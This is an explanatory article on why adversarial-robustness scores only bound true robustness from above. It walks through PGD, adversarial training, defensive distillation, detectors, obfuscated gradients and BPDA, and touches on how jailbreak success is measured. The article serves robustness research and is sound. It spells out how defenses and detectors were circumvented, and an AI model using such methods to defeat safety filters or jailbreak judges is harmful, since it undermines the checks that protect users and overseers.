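# Why progress in adversarial robustness is hard to measure

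## What a robustness score measures and why later attacks can lower it

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which are programs that assign labels to pictures. An attacker can make a classifier label a photograph of a truck "dog" by shifting the colours of its pixels by amounts too small for a viewer to notice. The altered photograph is an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has changed, within stated limits, so that a model gets it wrong. Researchers have studied such inputs in neural networks since 2013, partly for security, since spam filters, malware scanners and ad blockers all face people who want them to fail, and partly out of scientific interest, since a model that mislabels a truck after an invisible change has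 probably not learned very well what a truck is.

A defense is a change to a model, its training or its surroundings that is meant to make attacks fail. People who propose one usually report its robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still labels correctly under attack. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observe that other researchers quickly found the tests behind most proposed defenses to be wrong or incomplete. They also estimate that about ten papers propose defenses for every one that re-tests them. Careless testing explains some of the flawed results, and the rest arise because robust accuracy depends on which attacks somebody has thought to try.

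### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini and colleagues consider the claim unscientific without one, because no experiment could contradict it. The threat model has to limit the attacker's changes, because otherwise the attacker could replace a picture of a truck with a picture of a dog, and "dog" would be the right answer.

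A digital image stores the red, green and blue of every pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the usual limit applies to each of these numbers separately. Under a limit of 8/255, the attacker may raise or lower each number by at most 8. In symbols, if $x$ is the image and $\delta$ the change, the rule is $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$ with $\epsilon = 8/255$, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. In most of these tests, the attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. The most common test dataset is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 images set aside for testing.

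The limit on pixel changes isn't meant to describe a real attacker, who could also rotate the picture or cover part of it. It is useful because it is precise, and because a model that fails under tiny pixel changes will almost certainly fail under looser rules too. Defending against attacks within this limit has also proved hard enough. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give 8/255 as an example of a simple threat model and judge that robustness to such small perturbations remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

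The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the size of the change. In a white-box test the attacker has the model's weights and knows the defense, while in a black-box test the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or sometimes not even those. For example, a group at MIT trained a classifier of handwritten digits to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) and invited outsiders to attack it in the *MNIST Challenge* (2017). While the group kept the weights secret, the best submitted attack reduced the network's accuracy to 92.76%. After the group released the weights, attacks reduced the same network's accuracy to 88.00%.

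Testers generally prefer the white-box setting because of a principle from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that the designer of a cipher should assume the enemy knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to defenses, allowing only small secrets that the defender can easily replace and the attacker cannot extract. A defense may draw fresh random noise for every query, but it may not rely on hiding a single fixed vector added to the model's outputs, because an attacker can work out the vector by comparing those outputs with what an unprotected model would return.

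Testers must also keep to a defense's stated threat model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested each defense under the threat model its authors had stated. It is often easy to find an imperceptible change that exceeds the stated limit, but this would not contradict what was claimed for the defense.

### How an attack searches, and how training can use it

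Most white-box attacks on images treat the problem as hill climbing. A classifier has a loss $L$, a number that is small when the model confidently gives the right label $y$ and large when it does not. Training adjusts the weights to make the loss small. The attacker keeps the weights as they are and adjusts the image to make the loss large. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, write as

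$$\delta^{(i+1)} = \mathcal{P}\left(\delta^{(i)} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L\big(f(x+\delta^{(i)}),\, y\big)\right).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. PGD repeatedly takes the sign of this gradient, moves each value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction, and applies the projection $\mathcal{P}$, which returns any value beyond the limit to the limit. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of this kind, with a step size equal to the full permitted change.

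The search is short against an undefended model. Doldo and colleagues attacked one trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at a limit of 4/255, and needed a median of three steps per image. On defended models, some images are misclassified only after thousands of steps. On others, PGD starts to cycle. It steps outside the limit, the projection moves it back, and it returns to a point it has already visited. The same moves then repeat forever, so further steps are useless. A cycle often forms when the image really is robust, but it proves only that this run, with this starting point and step size, will never succeed.

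The same search can serve as a training method. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defense into one formula, with $\theta$ for the model's weights:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the allowed change to each image that raises the loss most, and the outer minimum is the training, which chooses weights that keep the loss low on the changed images. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so adversarial training approximates it. For each batch of training images, the trainer runs PGD against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to do better on the resulting images. Because the weights have changed, the next batch needs new adversarial examples.

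The CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues trained in this way labels 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, down from 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. It scores 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps (the attack used in training), and 45.8% under PGD with twenty steps. These robustness scores differ by more than ten points, even though the model, the images and the limit are the same. Mądry and colleagues also tried training against FGSM instead. At the larger limits, those networks learned to handle the narrow set of images that FGSM produces but had no resistance to PGD, so testing them with FGSM alone would have made them look robust.

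### Why every attack gives an upper bound

What a user would like to know does not mention attacks. True robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model labels correctly under *every* change the threat model allows. For $n$ test images and a classifier $c$,

$$R(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[c(x_i+\delta) = y_i\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. A single bad $\delta$ is enough to turn an image's contribution to zero. Checking them all is out of the question. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and each of them may take up to 17 values within the limit of 8, which makes for a count of possible images some 3,780 digits long.

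An attack $A$ picks out one allowed change $\delta_i^A$ for each image, and the published score is the share of images that survive it:

$$S_A(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[c(x_i+\delta_i^A) = y_i\big].$$

Since $\delta_i^A$ is one of the changes included in the minimum, each term in this sum is at least as large as the matching term in $R(c)$. Hence $R(c) \le S_A(c)$ for every valid attack. A weak attack also gives a correct upper bound on $R(c)$, but a less informative one.

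A model's best known robust accuracy is the share of images that have survived every valid attack so far. For fixed weights, fixed images and a fixed limit on changes to each image, a new attack can lower this number or leave it unchanged, and nothing can raise it. The number is therefore an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy. If the best known figures for two models are 60% and 50%, their true values may lie anywhere from 0 to 60% and from 0 to 50%, so the comparison does not settle which model is more robust. Settling it would require a lower bound for one model that is above the other's upper bound. Only a certificate, a proof that no allowed change to a given image alters the model's answer, supplies a lower bound.

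Athalye and colleagues describe an asymmetry in which an attacker has to find only one way to bypass a defense, while a defender "must show no attack can succeed".

Failed attacks still provide some evidence of robustness. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times from random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they granted that isolated worse points might exist. Later results on their models fit the conjecture rather well. When the organisers of the *MNIST Challenge* opened a leaderboard for white-box attacks on their digit classifier in November 2017, their own strongest attack reduced its accuracy to 89.62%. Twelve further entries, the last from August 2021, lowered that by 1.62 points in total. Such a small drop after almost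 four years of outside effort suggests that this upper bound is close to the classifier's true robustness. But this inference depends on how hard people tried and how varied their attacks were, which the score alone does not show.

### Ten images

A small example shows how new attacks can lower a robustness score. Suppose a model labels all ten of its test images correctly when they are unaltered. Attack A fools it on images 1 to 3, and attack B on images 3 and 4. Some years later, somebody invents attack C, which fools it on the remaining six.

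| Attack | Images on which it succeeds | Score under this attack alone | Score counting every attack so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 70% | 70% |
| B | 3, 4 | 80% | 60% |
| C (later) | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 40% | 0% |

A real attacker can choose a different method for each image. Using A on the first image and B on the fourth, the attacker succeeds on four images in total, so the score is 60%. An author who has A and B might instead report 70%, the lower of the two separate scores, which overstates robustness. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, recommends counting image by image and calls this attack bundling. Without it, the error can approach 100 percentage points. With $n$ images and $n$ attacks that each succeed on a different one, accuracy under any single attack is $1 - 1/n$, but accuracy against an attacker who can use all of them is zero.

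How much this matters in practice varies. Carlini and colleagues report that for image classifiers, the worst single attack often comes very close to the image-by-image count. Language models look different so far. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) studies jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its developer's rules. Across two families of attack and three models, it reports a gap of 18 to 33 percentage points between the best single setting of an attack and all tested settings together.

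A second model might score 50% on the same ten images under known attacks. Before attack C appears, the first model leads by 60% to 50%. Afterwards it trails by 0% to 50%, although neither model has changed. The second model's 50% is also an upper bound on its robustness, and an attack D may lower it.

Such reversals happen on real leaderboards, usually on a smaller scale. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, lists a model with an added component called MeanSparse. The model scored 75.28% under the site's standard attack, ahead of a competitor at 73.71%. An attack adapted to MeanSparse lowered the model's score to 73.10%, and the competitor now ranks first.

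### The contrast with ordinary test accuracy

A later attack can lower a model's robustness score but not its ordinary accuracy. Carlini's lecture slides, *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, show the difference between the two evaluations in a single line of code. The ordinary evaluation runs the model on `x_test`, a set of test images that exists before the model and stays the same. The robustness evaluation runs it on `A(x_test, model)`, the images that an attack `A` has made from the test images for this particular model. The robustness score therefore depends on the attack used, and somebody may later invent a better one.

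Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, compare ordinary test loss with loss measured under an attack. The average loss on held-out data is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss on new data. It can be too high or too low, and more data shrinks the error. The loss measured under an attack can only be too low, because the attack can miss bad inputs but cannot find ones that do not exist, and adding test images does not correct this. They call the gap between the true loss and the measured one the model's *obscurity* to that attack.

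Their re-tests show that obscurity can differ widely between defenses. One defense, a denoiser that cleans up images before classification, had scored 75% on ImageNet at a limit of 2/255, and a stronger attack reduced that to 0%. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues had scored 47% in their setup and fell only to just below 47%. The original scores did not show which defense would withstand re-testing. A score can be high because few adversarial examples exist or because the attack failed to find them, often due to gradient masking, in which the model's gradients mislead or stall the search.

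Sampling error is far too small to explain a collapse like the denoiser's 75-point fall. If a model's true share of correct answers is $p$, a test on $n$ images has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For $p = 0.5$, this is half a percentage point with 10,000 images and about 1.6 points with 1,000, the number that Athalye and colleagues used for ImageNet. If the re-test uses the same weights and the same images, sampling error cannot explain any of the change. Sampling error does matter for close rankings. The two leading RobustBench models are 0.6 points apart, which is not much more than the standard error of either score.

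In ordinary image classification, if a model gets 96% of a fixed test set right, anyone who runs the same weights on the same images will get the same figure, so the best result to date never falls. In robustness research, a later attack can lower any published score, including the best one. A chart of published records may therefore climb for years while the models behind it get no more robust.

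### Where the contrast is less clean

Ordinary benchmarks can mislead for other reasons, such as contamination. If test questions have leaked into the training data, a high score may reflect memorization. This was easy to check for with images, because researchers knew exactly which ones were in the training set and which were in the test set. For language models trained on much of the internet, Rando and colleagues write that a held-out test set "no longer really exists".

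Another problem is overfitting to the benchmark. The code on Carlini's slides contains a familiar loop that prints "State-of-the-art" if accuracy is above 96% and otherwise keeps adjusting the settings. After enough rounds against the same 10,000 images, the winning configuration wins partly because it happens to suit those images, and the test score is no longer an unbiased estimate. In both situations, the score overstates how well the model will do on new data, even though it was measured correctly and does not change. Robustness scores are subject to both problems, since authors also tune defenses against shared test sets, and to the added uncertainty about attacks.

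A best known score can only fall if the attacks that set it are valid. If an attacker's program exceeds the permitted change by a rounding error, or produces pixel values that no real image can have, the reported score may be too low, and correcting the error then raises it. Carlini says in the talk *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning* that mistakes are okay in evaluating a defense but not in evaluating an attack. For images, at least, a script can check whether an attack is valid. In the *MNIST Challenge*, the organisers' script confirmed that every submitted image stayed within the 0.3 limit, then counted the wrong labels.

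There is no such check for language models, because a judge, usually another model, has to decide whether a reply gives the attacker what the request was after. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automated judges with human ratings. On a set of 330 replies that were not outright refusals, the judging method of JailbreakBench, a widely used benchmark, had a precision of 64.7%, meaning that human raters considered more than a third of the attacks it counted as successful to be failures. Mu ran most of the methods on one shared model, so the figures describe the methods and not necessarily the original tools. The most accurate of the six still accepted 5.8% of failed attempts on the study's other set of replies.

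Repeated attempts increase the chance that a judge will record a false success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the probability of at least one false success in $K$ attempts as $1-(1-f)^K$, where $f$ is the probability that the judge wrongly accepts a failed attempt and its errors are assumed to be independent. With $f$ at 5.8% and ten attempts per request, the probability is 45%. A judge's errors on similar replies are probably not independent, which would lower the figure somewhat. Even so, false successes can make a language model's published robustness score too low at the same time as the failure to find the best attack makes it too high.

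## Defensive distillation and ten detectors, 2015 to 2017

In November 2015, *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) reported a defense that reduced an attack's success rate on a digit classifier from 96% to less than 0.5%. The defense adapted distillation, a technique in which one network learns from the outputs of another. Engineers normally used distillation to compress a large network into a small one, but Papernot and colleagues kept both networks the same size and called their version defensive distillation. It took little compute and needed no new architecture. OpenAI named it and adversarial training as the only two methods that had so far provided a significant defense.

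### How distillation works

The last layer of a classifier turns raw scores, called logits, into probabilities. With $z_i$ for the logit of class $i$ and a constant $T$ called the temperature, the probability of class $i$ is

$$F_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l/T}}.$$

Suppose a digit classifier gives "7" a logit of 5 and "1" a logit of 0, and ignore the other eight digits. At the usual temperature of 1, the probabilities are 99.3% and 0.7%. At a temperature of 5, the same logits give 73% and 27%. Defensive distillation uses a high temperature during training only:

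1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, for example 100.
2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities. These are the soft labels. A badly written 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, still at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

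Papernot and colleagues expected the soft labels to keep the second network from fitting its training images too tightly, so that its outputs would change less when an input changed slightly. They tested this with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which several of them had devised earlier. It uses gradients to pick a few pixels and changes each by a lot to produce a particular wrong label. They used 100 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 100 from CIFAR-10, and tried to get each image classified as each of the nine other classes, changing at most 112 input values each time. Distillation at a temperature of 100 reduced the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST (four successes in 900 attempts) and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

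They also found that the distilled network's average gradient was smaller than $10^{-40}$ on 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the ordinary network. They read this as a sign of a smoother and therefore more robust model. They argued that distillation would not start an arms race, because it was not clear how an attacker who knew about the defense could exploit that knowledge. They left other attacks to future work. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defense also stopped the single-step attack FGSM, which was older than the defense too.

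### Why the attacks stalled

Those tiny gradients have a less flattering explanation. Training pushes the probability of the right label towards 100%. At a temperature of 100, logits of 5 and 0 give only 51% and 49%, so to reach 99.3% the first network has to learn logits of about 500 and 0. The second network learns to match these probabilities at the same temperature, and its logits grow in the same way. When the temperature then goes back to 1, nothing divides the logits any more, and the probability of "1" becomes

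$$F_1 = \frac{e^{0}}{e^{500}+e^{0}} \approx 10^{-217}.$$

The smallest positive number that the usual 32-bit format can hold is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer rounds much smaller values to zero. When it rounds $F_1$ to zero, the gradient is also zero, because $\nabla_x F_1 = -F_1(1-F_1)\,\nabla_x g$, where $g$ is the gap between the two logits. This happens once the gap reaches about 104. At a temperature of 100, that includes every image where an ordinary network would have a gap of just over 1 or more.

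The network's labels, however, do not depend on the scale of the logits. A change to the image that moves the ordinary network's gap from 5 to −1 would move the distilled network's gap from 500 to −100, and both networks would label the image "1". In this idealized case, distillation removes no adversarial examples. Papernot and colleagues had derived that a higher temperature shrinks the gradients, but they assumed fixed logits, whereas the logits change during training.

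Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, checked this on a rebuilt version of the defense. The sum of the absolute values of an image's logits averaged 5.8 in the ordinary network and 482 in the one distilled at a temperature of 100. They modified JSMA to divide the logits by 100 before computing gradients, and made two smaller changes. The modified attack made the distilled network give the chosen wrong label to 96.4% of MNIST images, altering 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time and needed 45 pixels. The comparison gives no sign that distillation makes a network more robust, though it is a little unfair because they had tuned the attack to the distilled network.

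Vanishing gradients do not explain every failed attack on distilled networks. JSMA as first published computes its gradients from the logits, where they do not vanish, but it still fails. It weights changes in all the logits equally, including those of classes so improbable that the change does not affect the label, and larger logits make this flaw worse. FGSM kept failing even after division by the temperature, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

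### An attack on the logits

Dividing by the temperature repairs old attacks against this one defense. A month later, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, published an attack that avoids the problem altogether. PGD looks for the worst change within a fixed limit, while their attack looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label $t$. With $Z_i$ for the logit of class $i$, the version for ordinary (Euclidean) distance solves

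$$\min_{\delta} \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(x+\delta), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The first term keeps the change small, and the second measures how far the target label trails the leading one. For the digit above, with "1" as the target, the second term starts at 500 and falls steadily as the image changes, so the search always has a direction to follow. Once the target leads by $\kappa$, this term stops falling, and the search can lower the total only by shrinking the change. The constant $c$ balances the two terms, and a binary search finds a suitable value.

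The choice of objective affected how often attacks succeeded even without a defense. Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives on an ordinary MNIST network, each time aiming for the wrong label that was hardest to reach. The two that used logits always succeeded. In one setup, three of the objectives that used probabilities succeeded on only 17% to 24% of images.

Against distilled networks, the new attack succeeded on every image, on both datasets and under three measures of distance. Carlini and Wagner counted a success however large the change was, so the distances are more informative than the 100% success rate. For a randomly chosen target label, distillation raised the average Euclidean distance from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 distance nearly doubled, but a distance of 0.60 spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers of an image shifts each by less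 than 3 on the scale of 0 to 255. Temperature, which had seemed to be the source of the protection, made no difference to the new attack, with a correlation of −0.05 between temperature and distance. The success rate of JSMA, by contrast, fell from 91% at a temperature of 1 to 24% at 5.

### Gradient masking

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* introduced the term gradient masking for defenses that leave a model without useful gradients. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, explain the flaw with a thought experiment. An image classifier returns probabilities, such as 99.9% airplane and 0.1% cat, and a tiny change to the image shifts them slightly. If the owner switches it to return only the word "airplane", tiny changes have no visible effect, and the attacker has no gradient to follow. But the model still classifies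 every image as it did before the switch, including any airplane it mistook for a cat.

An attacker can get around the missing gradient by training a substitute, a separate network that imitates the defended one's outputs. The substitute has ordinary gradients, and adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, which researchers call transfer. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) reports that FGSM failed when applied directly to distilled networks but succeeded through a substitute, at all three temperatures tried. A white-box attacker, who has full access to the weights, could also have trained a substitute, so the direct test underestimated what such an attacker can do.

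Two other attacks confirmed the result. Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples for an ordinary network and raised $\kappa$ so that the network gave the wrong label by a wide margin. At $\kappa = 40$, all of these examples also fooled the distilled network, whereas about 20 was enough to fool a second undefended network. The attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which uses only the model's final label, also broke distillation. By then Papernot and Goodfellow had written that distillation and adversarial training, which at the time was usually done with FGSM, both accidentally mask gradients. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepts that attackers can evade the original method and proposes a revised one.

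The rounding problem can also arise in models not designed as defenses. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes ballot-mark classifiers that, after training, often gave one class a probability of exactly 1. This made their gradients zero, so they looked robust until the researchers changed the attack's loss function.

### Ten ways to detect an adversarial example

After several attempts to make networks classify adversarial examples correctly had failed, some researchers tried to detect and reject them instead, which seemed easier. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker. The first does not know that a detector exists and attacks only the classifier. The second knows the detector and all its parameters. The third knows how the defender trained the detector but has neither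 the detector nor its exact training data, so it trains its own copy, attacks that, and relies on the adversarial examples also fooling the original.

The most resistant of the ten used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of a network. The detector runs the classifier on the same image $L = 30$ times with different parts switched off, and measures how much the outputs $F_r(x)$ disagree:

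$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}\|F_r(x)\|^2 - \Big\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}F_r(x)\Big\|^2.$$

$U$ is 0 if all runs give the same probabilities, and 0.5 if half are certain of "truck" and half of "dog". The detector rejects any image for which $U$ exceeds 0.02, on the theory that real photographs get consistent answers and adversarial examples do not. On MNIST it caught 96% of the examples made with FGSM and JSMA, with fewer than 1% false alarms. It still caught 75% of the examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when they came from the stronger attack of 2016, run by someone unaware of the detector.

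Carlini and Wagner then attacked the classifier and the detector together, treating "rejected" as an eleventh class. The detector still caught 60% of the examples. Probabilities caused the problem, as they had with distillation. $U$ depends on them, and their size varies too much for any single constant $c$ to work. So Carlini and Wagner dropped $U$ from the objective. They sampled several copies of the network, each with a fixed set of parts switched off, and used the sum of the copies' logit losses to search for an image that every copy would give the target label. $U$ is small when all the copies agree, so the attack didn't need to compute it. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. A tester who stopped after the first attempt would have wrongly concluded that the detector catches most attacks, even by someone who knows how it works.

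The successful attack did need larger changes. The average distance rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, where people can almost notice the difference, and about fivefold on CIFAR-10, where the changes are still not noticeable. An attacker with limited knowledge succeeded on MNIST 90% of the time, or 98% with 15% larger changes. Carlini and Wagner call this detector the only one of the ten they did not break completely.

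Three of the detectors show how much depended on the attack:

| Detector and data | Caught, FGSM and JSMA | Caught, stronger attack unaware of the detector | Extra distance needed by an attacker who knows the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial examples, MNIST | nearly 100% | 98.5% | 10% |
| Second network reading the classifier's inner layers, CIFAR-10 | 99% | 81%, with 28% false alarms | 34% |
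| Dropout, MNIST | 96% | 75% | 80% |

Six of the ten detectors worked much less well than their authors had believed, even against the unaware attacker. The attacker with full knowledge evaded all ten. Five detectors made this attacker's task no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple datasets.

One detector used a statistical summary of the pixels to separate natural images from adversarial ones. It worked on MNIST because the border of an MNIST image is almost always pure black, and the attacks had left faint marks there. On CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border, the summary no longer differed between natural and adversarial images.

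Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors because they could not get the code, even on request. They found the second detector in the table very hard to train, and its score of 81% may partly reflect their rebuilt version. This uncertainty matters less for the attacks with full knowledge, which defeated detectors of every type, including several that had performed as claimed against older attacks.

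Papernot and colleagues could have asked in 2015 why JSMA failed against distillation, even though they could not have tested against an attack published in 2016. The change that makes JSMA work, dividing the logits by the temperature, required only knowledge of their own method. Since nobody can test against all future attacks, Carlini and Wagner recommend that a defense's designers find out why existing attacks fail and whether a small modification would make them work. An attack designed this way, after the defense is fixed and with knowledge of how it works, is called an adaptive attack. The tests of distillation and most of the detectors had relied on attacks that already existed. Researchers soon began to include stronger attacks in their tests, but new defenses appeared that seemed to withstand those as well. Many of them did so through what Athalye and colleagues named obfuscated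 gradients, which come in three types.

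## Nine defenses accepted at one conference in 2018

In January 2018, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, announced the papers it had accepted for its spring meeting. Three days later, Anish Athalye, a first-year graduate student at MIT, posted a web page claiming to have broken seven of the new defenses, as Tom Simonite reported in WIRED that March. Athalye had worked with Carlini and Wagner. The seven defenses included work from Google, Amazon and Stanford.

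In a talk on the work, Athalye and colleagues counted 13 defense papers at the conference, and they tested all nine that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They left out two papers that offered proofs and one that claimed robustness only against black-box attackers. Because they tested all nine instead of picking defenses that looked weak, their results show how well the field was testing its defenses that year.

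Athalye and colleagues first reproduced the original scores with the original, weaker attacks. They then attacked each defense under the threat model its authors had set, on the largest dataset for which they had claimed robustness. For defenses that make random choices, the attacker knew the probabilities of those choices but not their outcomes. Athalye and colleagues shared their results with the defenses' authors and published the attack code.

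| Defense | Data and limit | Score its authors reported | Score after the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | no comparable figure | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet, 0.005 (Euclidean) | over 60% | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | tested with one-step attacks only | 0% |
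| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, 0.005 (Euclidean) | 96% | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 45.8% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

The limits of 0.031 and 0.015 apply to each pixel value separately, and those marked Euclidean apply to a scaled distance over the whole image. Four papers (those on thermometer encoding, input transformations, random resizing and PixelDefend) also proposed adding adversarial training, but the table gives the scores without it.

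The first seven defenses in the table relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues use this term for gradient masking that results from how a defense is built, rather than masking that a network happens to learn in training. They count six of them as fully circumvented and the other, Defense-GAN, as partly circumvented.

Athalye and colleagues estimate that evaluation took up about half the length of most of the papers. Several papers even included attacks designed against their own defense, but those attacks failed because they could not get a useful gradient.

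### Shattered gradients

A gradient is shattered when a defense makes it nonexistent or wrong, usually by adding a step that has no useful derivative. Many of the 2018 defenses put such a step, $g$, in front of an ordinary classifier $f$, so the defended model computes $f(g(x))$. The step cleans the image but barely changes how it looks, so $g(x) \approx x$. A simple example is rounding each pixel value to the nearest of a few colour levels. A tiny change to the value usually doesn't change the rounded result, so the derivative is zero.

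A computer finds a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the image through the model, layer by layer, and the backward pass multiplies the derivatives of the layers together in reverse order. If one layer's derivative is zero, the product is zero, and the attack can't use the gradient to choose how to change the image.

Athalye and colleagues got around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real $g$ on the forward pass but replaces it on the backward pass with a similar function that has a derivative. Where $g(x) \approx x$, the simplest replacement is the identity function, whose derivative is 1. At an image $\hat{x}$, this gives

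$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

The attacker cleans the image, computes the gradient of the undefended classifier's loss at the cleaned image, and uses that gradient to update the original image. The gradient is slightly wrong at each step, but it is accurate enough to produce an adversarial example over many steps.

The forward pass has to use the real $g$, because otherwise the attack targets a different model. When Athalye and colleagues used the replacement on both passes, the attack was completely ineffective against PixelDefend and many times weaker against thermometer encoding.

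The detector in the table had a less obvious form of the problem. It measures how far an image lies from its nearest neighbours among normal images, as seen by the classifier's inner layers. Its designers tried to attack it by adding this measurement to the attack's objective, but the attack never succeeded. The measurement has a derivative, but the derivative describes only the distance to the current neighbours, and an attacker needs to move towards different ones. Athalye and colleagues instead ignored the detector and made adversarial examples that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images. Its designers had not offered it as a defense, though they had argued that it was hard to evade.

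### Thermometer encoding

*Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman et al., 2018) made the most impressive claim of the nine, reporting that it raised the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest known white-box attack from 50.00% to 79.16%.

An ordinary network receives a pixel value such as 0.66 as a single number. Thermometer encoding replaces it with a row of ones and zeros. With $l$ levels, the $k$-th entry is

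$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With ten levels, 0.66 is greater than the levels from 0.1 to 0.6 but not those from 0.7 to 1.0, so the network receives 1111110000. As the value rises, the ones fill the row from the left, like the liquid in a thermometer.

The idea came from a theory that adversarial examples exist because networks behave in a largely linear way, so thousands of tiny pixel changes can add up to a large change in the output. Thermometer encoding is meant to break this linearity. If an attacker raises a pixel from 0.66 to 0.691, the full permitted change of 0.031, its row stays the same. Raising a pixel from 0.68 by the same amount takes it past 0.7 and switches on the seventh entry.

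The encoding's derivative is also zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined, so PGD cannot work on it directly. Buckman and colleagues therefore devised an attack for encoded inputs, logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA). Under LS-PGA, a network with thermometer encoding alone kept 50% accuracy at a limit of 0.031. Adversarial training with seven steps of LS-PGA raised accuracy to about 80%.

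Their paper also showed that LS-PGA was missing adversarial examples. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary adversarially trained network and tested the thermometer network on them, and its accuracy fell to 67%. A white-box attacker can use transferred examples too, so the white-box accuracy should have been 67% at most, but LS-PGA gave 80%.

For BPDA, Athalye and colleagues needed a smooth stand-in for the encoding. They used

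$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min\big(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1\big).$$

For 0.66 this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding every entry up to a whole number recovers 1111110000. (Their paper's instruction to round down is evidently a slip, since it would give ten zeros.) The derivative of the stand-in is 1 for the first six entries and 0 for the other four. On the backward pass, the gradient for this pixel value is therefore the sum of the loss's gradients with respect to the first six entries, and it is no longer forced to be zero.

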